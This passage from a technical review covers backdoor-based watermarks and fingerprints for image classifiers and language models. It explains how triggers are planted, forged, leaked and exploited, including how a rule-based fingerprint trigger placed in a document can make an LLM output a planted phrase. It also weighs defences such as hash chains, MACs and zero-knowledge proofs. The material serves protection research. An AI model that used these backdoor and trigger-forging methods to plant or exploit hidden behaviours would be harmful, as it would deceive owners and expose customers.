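1. **Find the stamped images in the published dataset.** Added patterns leave unusual high-frequency signals, much like sharp edges. A detector that looks for these signals was 90.2% accurate on CIFAR-10 for BadNets and at least 99.1% accurate for the other five methods.
2. **Learn the target label.** The company sends the stamped images to its own model and reads off the answer.
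3. **Train a clean model** on the images that remain.
4. **Generate a new pattern.** A small network turns random noise into a stamp. Its training rewards a stamp that affects the marked model as the owner's does and leaves the clean model's answers alone.
5. **Run the owner's own statistical test** with the new stamp and present the result as counter-evidence.

Li, Liu and colleagues forged triggers for six watermarking methods, using two network architectures on CIFAR-10 and a 100,000-image subset of ImageNet. They tested BadNets and Blended with two patterns each, a small block in the corner and a thick line along the top, for 32 comparisons in all. The forged triggers look clearly different from the originals, but they produced the target label on 86.9% to 100% of images, compared with 81.0% to 100% for the originals. The lowest figure in each range comes from the same model, which was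 trained on the ImageNet subset and watermarked with a faint line.

The ownership test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme if the stamp had no effect. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant. The forged marks were stronger than the originals in some comparisons and weaker in others, although Li, Liu and colleagues summarise them as equal or superior. For a faint line on CIFAR-10 images, tested on one architecture, the forged mark had a p-value of 1.4 × 10^-121 and the original 5.0 × 10^-54. For an opaque line on the other architecture, the forged mark was weaker, at 3.2 × 10^-75 against 4.6 × 10^-92. These differences would not help an owner in a dispute, since all the values are far below 0.05.

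The test has less power when a service returns only labels. In the main results, the forged marks still passed wherever the originals did, though one forged mark's p-value appears as 0.015 in one table and as 0.15, which would fail, in another. In one of the 32 comparisons, both marks had a p-value of 1, so the owner could not have proved ownership with the genuine mark either.

The experiment's control has a weak point. A forged stamp is useful as evidence only if it has no effect on clean models. If it worked on every model, the data owner could discredit it by testing it on an unrelated one. Li, Liu and colleagues report a p-value of 1 for forged stamps on clean models, which is the right result. But in many comparisons they also report the same average effect, to two significant digits, for the original and the forged stamp, even when the forged stamp was generated with part of the training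 objective switched off. Two visibly different patterns would rarely agree so closely. Someone should repeat this control before relying on it.

They also prove that testing only a model's behaviour cannot distinguish two stamps that produce the same responses. The proof assumes that the second stamp exists, so only the experiments show how close a forger can get to making one.

#### Whether a forged mark would succeed in a dispute

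The usual remedy is for the owner to register a cryptographic hash of the pattern before release, because a pattern invented after the accusation cannot have an earlier date. According to Li, Liu and colleagues, dataset owners seldom do this because of the cost and trouble, and most simply publish a link. Model owners who follow the scheme of Adi and colleagues already publish dated commitments, so a forger with a working pattern still could not explain why the model also responds to the one the owner fixed earlier. The experiments did not involve a court or judge, so the effect of forged evidence on an undated claim is a prediction. Li, Liu and colleagues also forged only single marks, and they expect several independent marks with different target labels to make the attack much harder.

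A model thief could probably adapt the method, though this experiment didn't test that. He has no published dataset to search, but the owner's verification queries would give him stamped images. He wanted to avoid the expense of training a good clean model, but the generator often worked without one. In 14 of 16 tests without the clean model, the forged stamp still worked on more than 95% of images. In the other two, it worked on 16.5% and 45.3%.

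The forged stamps matter for security as well as ownership, because each is a working trigger that looks different from the one the owner planted. A customer who learns that the owner's stamp has leaked and blocks every image carrying it would still be vulnerable to someone who had generated a different one.

### How much control a leaked trigger gives

An outsider who has the stamp can choose which inputs the model gets wrong, but the owner has already chosen the label it will give them. A stamp that makes a model label any image "airplane" is of little use to most people. A stamp would be more useful in a system that sorts applications into "approve" and "refuse", where either label is likely to suit somebody. The movie-review experiment of Li, Zhu and colleagues also has two labels, positive and negative, and one planted word determines which one the model gives. An owner can therefore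 limit the damage in advance by picking a target label that nobody would want. The outsider also has to get the stamp into the input of a marked model that is in use. These image experiments added it to the image files, which is easier than putting a sticker in front of a camera.

Skilled attackers may not need the stamp, because they can often fool a clean classifier with small, calculated changes to an image. The relatively harmful degree does not account for such attacks, because it subtracts only the mistakes a clean model makes on stamped images. But calculating these changes takes effort and usually some access to the model. Using a leaked stamp requires neither, and the same stamp works on nearly every image and on every copy of the model that still has the mark.

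The harmful degree can also overstate the danger of a fixed list. Suppose an owner trains a model to give wrong labels to 100 photographs. The harmful degree on that list would be 1.00, the same as for BadNets, yet nobody could use the list to change the model's answer on any other photograph. The measure has no clear meaning for the abstract pictures of Adi and colleagues, because those pictures have no true class.

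A memorised fingerprint on a language model gives outsiders as little control over other inputs as a fixed list does. A rule-based fingerprint is riskier, because an outsider can put its trigger words in a document that somebody else asks the model to summarise. That person would then get the planted phrase instead of a summary. This is a nuisance, and possibly a serious one if another program acts on the output without a person checking it. But the error is easier to notice than a classifier wrongly labelling a review "positive", because a reader can see that the phrase is irrelevant.

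The four dataset studies tested only classifiers, and the text classifiers were small networks of types that predate today's language models. Their success rates of close to 100% may not hold for fingerprints on large language models. The studies did not measure whether a leaked rule still works after customers fine-tune their copies, or when the trigger words are far apart in a long document. Kaneko's experiments used language models, but they only reconstructed a planted rule. Measuring how often an outsider could then use the rule against another user's input would require a separate test on marked models that customers have already adapted.

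## Ways to verify ownership without giving the trigger away

Every misuse above starts with a leaked trigger. Triggers usually leak when the owner verifies ownership, because doing so reveals them to the accused and often to a judge. Some proposals keep the trigger out of the queries, while others accept that it will leak and try to make it nearly useless afterward.

### Querying the edge of a class

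Guo, Li and colleagues, in *ZeroMark* (2024), found a way to check for a stamped pattern without sending a single stamped image. They designed it for watermarked datasets and for services that return only labels. The owner sends boundary samples, which are images so close to the line between two classes that a tiny change flips the model's answer. Write *f*_y(*x*) for the model's score for label *y* on image *x*. The margin

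φ_y(*x*) = *f*_y(*x*) − (the highest score among the other labels)

is positive when the model answers *y* and zero on the boundary.

The boundary gives the mark away because the stamped training images taught the model that the stamp raises the score of the target label. Take an image on the edge of "airplane" and look for the small change in its pixels that would raise the airplane score fastest. The direction of that change is called the gradient. If "airplane" is the target label of a marked model, the gradient tends to resemble the stamp in the place where the stamp would go. On the edges of the other classes it does not. An owner who knows the stamp can therefore look for the resemblance without sending the stamp:

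1. **Find the nearest boundary sample.** The owner starts from an ordinary image and searches for the closest image on the edge of a class.
2. **Estimate the gradient.** The owner cannot see the scores, so the owner adds faint random noise to the boundary sample many times and records which versions receive the label. Averaging the noise according to the answers gives an estimate.
3. **Compare it with the stamp.** Cosine similarity is 1 when two patterns point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The owner subtracts the average similarity to several random patterns, which removes resemblance due to chance.
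4. **Test the difference.** After doing this for 500 images, the owner runs a statistical test on whether the highest similarities for the target label exceed those for the other labels.

For marks like BadNets, Guo and colleagues prove that the similarity approaches 1 as the search in the first step continues, if the number of marked training images grows without limit. In practice, similarities are much lower because the owner can only estimate the gradient. Averaged over four kinds of mark, the highest similarities for the target label were 0.17 on CIFAR-10 and 0.19 on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with about 0.03 for the other labels. The test uses only the highest values because, in one trial on CIFAR-10, roughly 74% of the gradients for the target label were no more similar to the stamp than those for other labels. If 26% of images give a clear signal, a random sample of 16 has a 99% chance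 of including at least one of them.

The test identified every model trained on marked data, with p-values between 10^-12 and 10^-67. The p-value was at least 0.74 for clean models and for models that carried somebody else's mark.

Guo and colleagues measured how much the queries disclose by comparing them with stamped images, using mutual information among other measures. Mutual information is higher the more one set of images reveals about another. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the boundary samples scored 18.1, compared with 15.9 for ordinary images and 64.3 for the stamped images themselves. Shrinking or distorting the stamp lowered the score only to about 55.

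But the accused can compute the same gradients as the owner, because the log of queries and answers contains all the data that the owner uses to estimate them. He does not know which stamp to compare them with, and each gradient estimate is noisy, but averaging several hundred might reveal a pattern. Guo and colleagues report that the method withstands fine-tuning, pruning and other countermeasures. They concede that only experiments, not a proof, support their claim that an accused user cannot recover the mark from the queries.

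A judge still needs the owner's pattern to repeat the calculation. The owner should also have committed to the pattern before the dispute, because a cheat could otherwise estimate the gradients of someone else's model and then draw a pattern to match.

Verification took nearly 30 minutes on CIFAR-10, and it needs many queries. An owner who used 100 noisy copies per search step and 30 steps for each of 500 images would send 1.5 million queries, which a service might notice or refuse. The method requires a target label, so it fails for untargeted marks. It also wouldn't work for a fixed list of abstract pictures, because they share no pattern. A stamp planted by a model owner should behave like a dataset stamp under this method, though the experiments covered only datasets.

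### Answers that depend on the questions

A memorised fingerprint on a language model has no pattern to look for either, so the owner has to send the secret prompt itself. A cheat could also record the replies of a stranger's model and claim them as a fingerprint. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, make this harder by letting a hash function choose the answers. A hash function turns any text into a number that nobody can predict or steer without computing it. Chain and Hash works as follows:

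1. The owner writes ten questions. They can be strings of random tokens, which a model memorises more firmly, or natural but unusual questions, which a thief finds harder to filter.
2. The owner fixes a list of 256 short answers, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt".
3. For each question, the owner hashes that question together with all ten questions and the whole answer list. The last byte of the result is a number from 0 to 255, which picks the answer.
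4. The owner fine-tunes the model to give these answers.

Changing one question changes the answers to all ten, which is why the method is called a "chain". In a dispute, the owner presents the questions, the answer list and the hash function, and anyone can recompute the expected answers. Two matches out of ten are enough to pass the test. Russinovich and colleagues found that unmarked models gave a planted answer less than once in 1,000 tries. At that rate, an unrelated model would pass about once in 22,000 cases.

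Russinovich and colleagues calculate that the chance of guessing all ten answers is at most one in 256^10, but their rule requires only two correct answers, so a cheat could search for a set of questions that passes. He could put 20 questions to a stranger's model and draw up an answer list that includes its replies. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten of the 20 questions, and each choice produces a new set of hashes, which he can compute on a laptop without querying the model again. About one choice in 1,500 would match the recorded replies at least twice, so he would find more than 100 sets that pass. They settle rival claims by asking who can show a fingerprint on the earliest published version of the model, but the cheat could run his search on that version. A dated commitment to the questions, made before the model's release, would stop him.

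The accused sees each question the owner sends, and a judge needs all ten because every answer depends on the whole set. One public dispute therefore uses up a chain, and the owner needs a new one for the next dispute. Outsiders learn only ten odd questions to which the model replies with something like "Sure".

Fresh chains are useful only if they survive in the stolen copy. In tests, four language models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, gave the planted answers with a probability of 94% to 100%. Most benchmark scores barely changed, although one model lost 6.2% on school mathematics. Fine-tuning made verification slower, and one model fine-tuned on medical conversations needed up to 25 trials for a 99% chance of two correct answers. When another language model rewrote every reply, two of the ten planted answers survived, which only just meets the threshold.

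### Planting more fingerprints than the owner will use up

*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) assumes the worst case, in which each fingerprint becomes public and useless after a single test, so an owner needs many of them. Earlier methods could embed only a few, because training a model to give arbitrary answers to natural questions distorts its other behaviour. In the paper's tests, performance dropped sharply after 256 such fingerprints. Gibberish prompts do less damage, but a thief can recognise and block them.

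Their solution pairs a natural prompt with an answer that is unlikely but still makes sense. They have a language model write the opening of an ordinary sentence. Then they rank all possible next tokens by the probability the unmarked model gives them, skip the top tokens that together make up 80% of the probability, and pick one of the next three at random. In one example, the prompt is "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role", and the planted continuation begins "as enzymes in the body". The unmarked model would rarely continue that way, but a small adjustment is enough to make it do so. On average, the chosen token had a probability of 1.4% before training.

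They also use two safeguards during training: they move the weights three-quarters of the way back towards the original model after each step, and they mix in ordinary text that the original model generated. The table shows what each choice contributed when they planted 1,024 fingerprints in Llama-3.1-8B. The score is an average over six standard benchmarks, and the last column gives the share of fingerprints that still worked after fine-tuning on a common set of instructions.

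| Planted answer | Safeguards | Benchmark score | Fingerprints left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random token | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random token | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Plausible but unlikely | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Plausible but unlikely | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

The choice of answer made the biggest difference. The safeguards improved the score further but made the model lose some fingerprints, since they keep it close to a version that never learned them. With this method, Nasery and colleagues planted 24,576 fingerprints and report no significant drop in the benchmark score. Three other models, from the Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, lost about 5% of their scores. When the owner had planted 8,192 fingerprints, more than 60% survived fine-tuning. As the owner plants more, a smaller share survives, but the total number of survivors still grows.

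Plausible answers have a drawback, which is that an unrelated model is more likely to give one by chance. If the owner sends *M* fingerprints and requires *m* matches, and each answer was a random choice among *k* tokens, the probability of a false match is at most

exp(−(2/*M*)(*m* − *M*/*k*)²)

With *k* = 3, an owner who sends 100 fingerprints and requires 55 matches has a false-match risk of at most about one in 12,000. If 60% of the fingerprints have survived, a stolen copy will match about 60 of the 100. A supply of 8,192 would last for 81 such disputes, even if each fingerprint can be used only once.

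A leaked fingerprint pair does almost no harm, because an outsider learns only that the model finishes one sentence in a slightly unusual way. The pair also does not directly reveal the others. However, Nasery and colleagues produced the prompts by asking a public model for sentences that begin with common English words. A thief who draws prompts from the same source and has the unmarked model to compare against might find fingerprints that the owner has never sent.

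Benchmarks may also miss some of the damage. Service operators usually put standing instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of each user's message. When Russinovich and colleagues retested the method with system prompts such as an instruction to answer like a pirate, the share of working fingerprints fell from 100% to below 10%. Enabling an option in the published code raised it to about 90%, but the model then no longer followed system prompts reliably on ordinary questions. Nasery and colleagues had found a smaller drop in detection in their own tests, from 99% to 55%, when a prompt was placed around the user's input. Training with a variety of system prompts restored detection to 98.5%.

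### Users who pool their copies

An owner who licenses a model to many companies can put different fingerprints in each copy to identify which company leaked it. But several licensees can compare their copies, and if one copy answers a prompt differently from the others, they have probably found a fingerprint. They can then return the majority answer or refuse to reply.

Nasery and colleagues counter this by placing each fingerprint in a random selection of the copies. Some fingerprints will then be in every copy the group holds, so comparing those copies cannot expose them. The owner sends all the fingerprints to the suspect service. For each one that works, the owner gives a point to every copy that contains it, then names the copy with the most points. In a simulation with 2,048 copies and groups of three, each fingerprint had a 24.3% chance of being placed in a given copy. The owner identified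 a member of the group almost every time once there were more than 2,048 fingerprints in total, or about 500 per copy. With 2,048 fingerprints, an average of about 29 would be in all three of the group's copies.

They also prove that enough fingerprints will catch at least one member of any group, provided the group gives the shared answer whenever all its copies agree. The number required is proportional to 2^*K* × *K*^(*K*+1) for a group with *K* copies, a factor that rises from 648 for three copies to 500,000 for five. Nasery and colleagues consider large groups unlikely, because answering each query with *K* copies costs *K* times as much.

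Russinovich and colleagues instead make every pair of copies share at least two fingerprints. This takes *N*(*N* − 1) fingerprints for *N* copies, which is manageable for a few copies. For 2,048 copies, it would take about 4.2 million, with 4,094 in each.

### A check that runs beside the model

Any fingerprint trained into a model interferes with its ordinary behaviour to some degree. *Performance-lossless Black-box Model Watermarking* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) leaves the weights unchanged and adds a small program to the service that runs the model. The program looks for a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag computed from a message and a secret key. Without the key, nobody can compute a valid tag for a new message. Unlike the digital signatures of Goldwasser and colleagues, a MAC is made and checked with the same key.

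1. To make a trigger, the owner takes any prompt, computes its tag, converts the tag into tokens and attaches them to the end.
2. When a query arrives, the program splits off the end and checks whether it is the right tag for the rest.
3. If the tag is valid, the service replies with a statement of ownership, such as "I am model B from owner A!" Otherwise, it returns the model's answer unchanged.

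Because the weights stay the same, the service behaves differently only when it receives a valid tag. Zhao and colleagues prove that anyone who could trigger the ownership reply without the key could also forge the MAC, which cryptographers consider infeasible. This holds even for someone who has seen many earlier triggers, since each tag fits only its own prompt. An eavesdropper can resend an intercepted trigger, but the owner can record used prompts and accept each only once.

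The check is also fast. Zhao and colleagues measured about 0.014 milliseconds for a MAC, compared with about 0.74 milliseconds for one common type of digital signature. However, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 512-bit tag takes about 33 random-looking tokens, which a simple filter for unnatural text could catch. An improved version builds on existing watermarks for generated text to make the exchange harder to recognise and disrupt.

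The scheme is meant to catch a company that buys access to the owner's service and misleads its own customers about which model they are using. If the company resells a well-known model as its own, a trigger sent through its app returns the ownership statement, whereas if it sells a cheap model under the well-known name, the trigger does not return the statement. A company selling the cheap model could still pass the check by forwarding only suspicious-looking prompts to the real one.

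Zhao and colleagues exclude stolen weights from their threat model, and the mark would not have helped in the Mistral leak. The mark is in the program, so a thief who copies only the weights gets an unmarked model. A thief who also takes the program can delete the mark. He also gets the key, because checking a tag requires the same key as making one, and he can write valid triggers for the owner's service until the owner changes the key. A signature scheme would keep the signing key from him. The mark also disappears if someone trains a new model on the service's answers.

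### Proving that a mark exists without showing it

In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Adi and colleagues sketched such a proof for their abstract pictures in 2018. *ZKROWNN* (2023) turned the idea into a working framework, and a later survey, *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025), still presents it as the first to cover the whole process. The owner of a marked model *M* claims that a suspect model *M*′ derives from it:

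1. A one-time setup turns the procedure for reading the mark into a circuit, a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations. It yields one key for making proofs and another for checking them.
2. The owner runs the circuit on *M*′, with the trigger and the mark as secret inputs, and generates a proof that *M*′ produces the mark when it receives the trigger.
3. Anyone with the checking key can verify the proof without learning the trigger or the mark.

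The verifier can check the proof without any back-and-forth with the owner. The proof is the same size for every model, and the communication totals a few kilobytes. The owner does most of the computing, because the circuit has to reproduce the model's calculations up to the point where the watermark is embedded. Larger models therefore need larger circuits.

*ZKROWNN* uses an earlier technique that hides the mark in the internal values of one layer, and a service that returns only labels or text does not expose those values. The owner therefore needs the suspect model's parameters up to that layer, which a thief will not provide unless a court orders him to. From the proof, the accused learns that his model carries a mark but not how to trigger it. He can still try to remove the mark by general retraining.

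The framework also assumes a semi-honest owner, meaning one who follows the procedure. This is a strong assumption when the claimant's honesty is in dispute, because a cheat could choose a trigger and a mark to fit someone else's model and generate a valid proof from them. A dated commitment would also prevent this.

The simpler alternative is to use a trusted third party. *Knowledge-Free Black-Box Watermark and Ownership Proof for Image Classification Neural Networks* describes the usual arrangement, in which the owner gives the evidence to an arbiter, who runs the verification independently. This takes few resources and works through an ordinary query interface, but the arbiter learns the triggers, and the arbiter's queries reveal them to the accused. Zhao and colleagues would give only a trusted third party access to their trigger generator, and that party could then produce valid triggers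 for any prompt. Russinovich and colleagues present Chain and Hash as a way to avoid needing a trusted third party, but their verification gives whoever checks the claim access to the whole chain.

### Declaring the mark to an auditor in confidence

An owner could also tell an auditor about the watermark before the audit, so that a scanner's alarm does not count against the model. The auditor would compare the scanner's findings with the declared triggers, check that the planted answers are harmless, and investigate any other findings as possible attacks. The auditor would then hold the same secrets as an arbiter, with the same risks if they leak.

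Declaring fingerprints to an auditor works badly for an owner who keeps some in reserve. If the owner declares one chain and keeps five back, the auditor may find five unexplained backdoors, so a full declaration has to include all six. An owner with 24,576 fingerprints can spread the risk of disclosure over many disputes, but declaring them all puts them in one place. A single leak from the auditor's files would then let a thief train every fingerprint out of a stolen copy.

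The owner can limit what an auditor learns about the trigger by handing over less. If the watermark uses signatures, the auditor needs to see the circuit and the verification key but not the signing key, so they can confirm what the trigger does without being able to make one. If it uses a MAC, the owner could show the checking program with the key removed. If it uses a list of fingerprints, the owner could deposit a separate commitment to each one and open only those that match something the scanner has found. If the scanner finds nothing, the auditor learns only how many fingerprints there are.

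An owner who declares a watermark may still have concealed a second backdoor, and a dishonest owner could declare a harmful backdoor as a watermark, so the auditor has to judge the planted behaviour itself. A watermark that makes a chatbot say "Sure" to ten strange questions is easy to accept, but one that approves any loan application containing a certain pattern is a security problem, whatever its purpose. Confidentiality also hides the trigger from lawful customers, who cannot block or remove a watermark they don't know about.

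## Tests of marks limited to harmless outputs

Customers who cannot block or remove a mark are safe only if its trigger is of little use to outsiders. Several designs try to ensure this by restricting how a marked model responds to the trigger. Some allow the model to make mistakes, as long as nobody can predict them. Others allow only correct answers, or leave the answers unchanged and put the mark in the model's confidence. Researchers call nearly all of these designs harmless, but they mean different things by the word, and some inferred harmlessness from the design instead of measuring it.

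### Unpredictable errors

In 2022, Li, Bai and colleagues proposed an untargeted watermark for datasets. The data owner stamps 10% of the training images and gives each stamped image a label drawn at random from all the classes. Because the stamp appears with every label about equally often, training pushes the model towards similar probabilities for all classes when the stamp is present. The class with the highest probability then depends on accidental details of the image, so the model may label one stamped car a frog and the next a ship, whereas a targeted mark would make it label every stamped car an airplane.

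Anyone who inspects the dataset may notice a car labelled "frog", so a clean-label version keeps every label correct and changes only the images. A generator network gives each image its own faint alteration. Training alternates between fitting a classifier to the altered dataset and adjusting the generator so that this classifier gets altered images wrong and spreads its probabilities over many classes. Models later trained on the dataset pick up the same weakness.

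To measure unpredictability, Li, Bai and colleagues define prediction dispersibility. Take all the triggered test images whose true class is *j*, and let *P*ᵢ be the share of them that the model labels *i*. The entropy of these shares is

entropy(*P*) = −Σ *P*ᵢ ln *P*ᵢ

The entropy for a true class is zero if all its images get the same label and highest if they spread evenly over all the labels. Dispersibility is the average of this entropy over the true classes, weighted by the number of images in each. With ten classes and natural logarithms, its maximum is ln 10, or about 2.30. Raising *e* to the power of the dispersibility gives a more intuitive figure, the number of equally likely labels that would be just as hard to predict. The last column of this table, for CIFAR-10, gives this number.

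| Mark | Training labels | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success rate | Dispersibility | Equally likely labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (targeted) | Changed | 91.5% | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Untargeted, random labels | Changed | 90.6% | 92.3% | 2.25 | 9.5 |
| Sleeper Agent (targeted) | Correct | 86.1% | 70.6% | 1.01 | 2.7 |
| Untargeted, clean labels | Correct | 87.0% | 89.8% | 1.26 | 3.5 |

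An untargeted mark succeeds when the model outputs any wrong label. With ten classes, the random-label version's outputs are almost as unpredictable as possible. The clean-label version's outputs are much easier to predict, and only slightly harder than those of Sleeper Agent, a targeted mark that often misses its target. On 50 classes of ImageNet, the two untargeted marks scored 2.72 and 2.40 for unpredictability, against 0 for BadNets.

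Both marks work as evidence. The owner compares the probability that the suspect model gives the correct label with and without the trigger, using only images that the model already classifies correctly. On CIFAR-10, the p-values for marked models were 10^-36 with random labels and 10^-14 with clean labels, while every unmarked model had a p-value above 0.95. The highest p-value for a marked model was 0.0032, with clean labels on ImageNet. The marks also lowered accuracy on ImageNet, from 67.3% for an unmarked model to 62.6% with random labels and 59.6% with clean labels.

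Li, Bai and colleagues conclude that the mark is harmless because nobody can use it to choose the model's answer. That holds for a single photograph. But an outsider who can submit many stamped photographs gets a given label about one time in ten, so 22 photographs give a 90% chance of getting it at least once. In a system with two answers, such as "approve" and "refuse", random labels offer little protection, because about half of the stamped applications would be approved.

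Many attackers don't need a particular answer either. Almost any mistake will do for someone who wants a content filter to miss a banned picture or a car to miss a stop sign, and the random-label mark causes mistakes on 92.3% of triggered images. Further training does not reliably fix this, since both versions still caused errors on more than 55% of triggered images after fine-tuning. In their discussion of social impact, Li, Bai and colleagues more cautiously describe the mark as having "minor threats" compared with targeted backdoors, and they acknowledge that an attacker could use the technique too.

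### Correct answers to hard images

A year later, in *Domain Watermark*, Guo and colleagues counted random errors as harm too, since the owner still identifies a marked model by its mistakes. Their method trains a model to correctly classify some strange images that unmarked models get wrong. Like the untargeted watermark, it marks datasets.

The owner first has to find a kind of image that is hard for classifiers in general but still has a clear correct answer. Guo and colleagues call this a hardly-generalized domain, and they search for it by training two networks against each other:

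1. **A transformer network distorts the training images.** It passes each image through four filters of different sizes, shifts the results, and blends them back into one picture.
2. **It learns to make the distortion hard to follow.** Its training reduces the mutual information between the features that a classifier extracts from the distorted image and from the original. The less the two have in common, the less the classifier's knowledge of ordinary images helps it.
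3. **It has to preserve the class.** A penalty keeps the average features of distorted cats close to those of ordinary cats.
4. **A classifier learns to cope.** It trains on both kinds of image and tries to bring their features back together, which forces the transformer to find distortions that resist this.

The theory behind the second step only raises the upper bound on a classifier's error, so experiments have to show that the images are hard to classify. In those experiments, an unmarked model classified 13.1% of the distorted CIFAR-10 images correctly, barely more than the 10% expected from guessing.

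The distorted images look so odd that a thief would spot them in the dataset and delete them. The owner therefore publishes ordinary-looking images with faint changes, at most 16 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel, and leaves all labels correct. Guo and colleagues choose the changes so that they push a model's weights in the same direction during training as the distorted images would. They also penalise changes that help the model with three other distortions, so that the mark stays specific to the secret one. With 10% of the images altered, they obtained these results, including some for STL-10, a small collection of photographs in ten classes:

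| Dataset | Ordinary images right (marked model) | Hard images right (marked model) | Hard images right (unmarked model) | Harmful degree | Harmful degree of the random-label untargeted mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 90.5% | 13.1% | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| STL-10 | 84.6% | 82.0% | 9.5% | 0.18 | 0.80 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 59.1% | 58.1% | 6.0% | 0.42 | 0.84 |

The marked model's 58% accuracy on hard images from Tiny-ImageNet is close to its 59.1% on ordinary ones, so the drop reflects the difficulty of the dataset more than a failure of the mark. Owners can still tell it from an unmarked model, which would get about 6% of the hard images right. The formal test checks whether the model gives the correct label the same probability on hard images as on ordinary ones, within a margin of 0.25. The p-values were 10^-54 on CIFAR-10 and 10^-6 on Tiny-ImageNet for marked models, and at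 least 0.90 for models not trained on the marked data. Marked models were right on only 10% to 15% of images with other distortions, so they had not simply become better at distorted images in general.

The mark also transfers reliably to models the owner has never seen. In tests with four architectures for preparing the marked CIFAR-10 data and four for training on it, the trained models classified between 89.0% and 92.4% of hard images correctly in every combination.

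A mark based on competence can lead to false accusations, because a developer with better training methods might build a model that handles the hard images without the marked data. Guo and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out. When they trained clean models with strong data augmentation (random flips, rotations and colour shifts), accuracy on the hard CIFAR-10 images rose to 30%, still far from matching a model trained on the marked data. These were small classifiers trained from scratch in 2023, and a developer who starts from a large pre-trained vision model may do much better. For disputed cases, Guo and colleagues suggest an official registry whose staff could inspect the accused company's training data, with compensation for companies found innocent.

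Disclosing the owner's test queries does far less damage when a mark produces only harmless outputs. An outsider who logs the queries obtains images that a marked model reads correctly, which cannot help anyone fool the model and harm its customers. A thief can still use them to remove the mark, and with it the owner's evidence, by training the stolen copy to misread those images. This does not make the copy less useful, since ordinary users never send such images.

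### Three meanings of "harmless"

Three people worked on both the untargeted watermark and the domain watermark, so the second paper partly revises their own earlier claim. The two papers' results do not conflict. Dispersibility measures how hard it is for an outsider to predict the wrong answer, and the harmful degree measures how often the answer is wrong. High dispersibility hinders an attacker who wants one specific label, but an attacker who wants a filter to fail cares only about the harmful degree and would find the random-label mark nearly as useful as BadNets.

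The stricter reading is safer, since most attackers can profit from an arbitrary error in at least some applications. Even so, the harmful degree has weaknesses. For the domain watermark, it equals one minus the model's accuracy on hard images, so the figure of 0.10 on CIFAR-10 restates how well the mark works and is not separate evidence of safety. Guo and colleagues also count a mark as harmful only if its harmful degree is above 0.5, which is too lenient for tasks with two classes. A mark that made a loan model answer at random would score about 0.5 and could pass as harmless.

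Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022) use a third, stricter definition in *MOVE*, which requires a marked model to behave like one trained on unmarked data and to bring no new security risks. From this definition it follows, as they infer, that nobody can verify a harmless mark through a service that returns only labels, because the marked and unmarked models would return the same ones. The domain watermark fails this definition because a marked model answers hard images differently, but an owner could verify it from labels alone by counting correct answers. Label-only verification is therefore possible if harmless means "no extra mistakes", but if it means "no difference", the owner needs other evidence.

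### Errors that weaken the model elsewhere

None of these definitions covers how a mark affects the classification of images without the trigger. Marking barely changes accuracy on ordinary test images, but accuracy does not measure resistance to evasion attacks, which make small calculated changes to an image and can fool even a clean classifier. *Reliable Model Watermarking* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that these attacks succeed significantly more often on models with error-based marks than on unmarked models. The study covers marks planted by model owners, not dataset marks.

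They explain this by shortcut learning. Teaching a model to map certain inputs to wrong labels creates an easy route from one to the other, and an attacker can find a nearby route by optimisation without seeing the trigger. Earlier watermarking researchers had tried reconstructing triggers this way and dismissed the risk because the reconstructed patterns did not match the real ones. Zhu and colleagues point out that an attacker doesn't need an exact match, since a rough approximation often activates a backdoor too.

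Using random labels does not avoid the problem. Zhu and colleagues cite theoretical work in which memorising any mislabelled data makes a model less robust, and the risk from purely random labels rivals that from sophisticated poisoning. They also built an attack on marks made of mislabelled images with no common pattern. The attack assumes that someone added one invisible pattern to all of those images and that this pattern caused the wrong labels. An optimiser then searches for a pattern whose removal would restore the correct labels. Adding that pattern to new images is likely to confuse the model.

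This attack weakens one argument for using a fixed list of secret inputs. If the list consists of ordinary photographs with wrong labels and it leaks, an attacker can turn it into a pattern for use on other photographs. The attack needs the correct label of every image on the list, so it does not apply directly to abstract pictures, which have none. Stamped marks expose customers from the day they install the model, even if the owner never discloses the mark.

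Zhu and colleagues conclude, like Guo and colleagues, that a safe mark has to consist of correct answers. A model owner can apply this more directly than a data owner, by training on the secret images themselves. Zhu and colleagues generate these images with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise step by step. They want images that have an obvious correct label but that ordinary classifiers get wrong, that look like normal data, and that keep working when a thief adapts. The owner trains the model to classify the images correctly and later checks a suspect model through its ordinary answers.

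Their other change concerns theft by distillation. Marks usually survive distillation by making the model wrong in a whole region around each secret image, so more durable marks do more damage. Zhu and colleagues instead train the protected model to be easy to imitate, so that a copy also learns its unusual ability to classify the secret images. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette (a small subset of ImageNet), they report better resistance to evasion attacks and mark removal than the best earlier methods. However, a model that is easy to imitate may also be easier to steal, which an owner would want to test before adopting the method. Realistic images are also likely to work as a secret for less time than strange ones, because better classifiers will learn to recognize them without the mark.

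### Marks outside the predicted label

An owner who accepts the strictest definition of harmlessness, no difference in the labels, can still place a mark in the probabilities or the weights. *Explanation as a Watermark*, a 2025 conference paper by Shao, Li and colleagues, hides the mark in the feature attribution of one secret input, which measures how much each part of the input matters to the answer. Researchers normally use feature attributions to explain a model's decisions.

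Suppose the owner wants to embed 256 bits, each either +1 or −1, in an image classifier. The owner chooses one trigger image and reads the bits as follows:

1. Divide the image into 256 parts and make masked copies of it. By default there are 256 copies, each with one part blacked out.
2. Send the copies to the model and record the probability it gives to the correct class for each one. Collect these numbers in a vector *v*.
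3. Fit a linear model that predicts *v* from which parts were visible. If the matrix *M* records the visible parts of each copy, the importance of the parts is *W* = (*M*ᵀ*M* + λ*I*)⁻¹*M*ᵀ*v*, where λ is a small constant that stabilises the result.
4. Take the sign of each number in *W*. A positive sign is +1 and a negative sign is −1.

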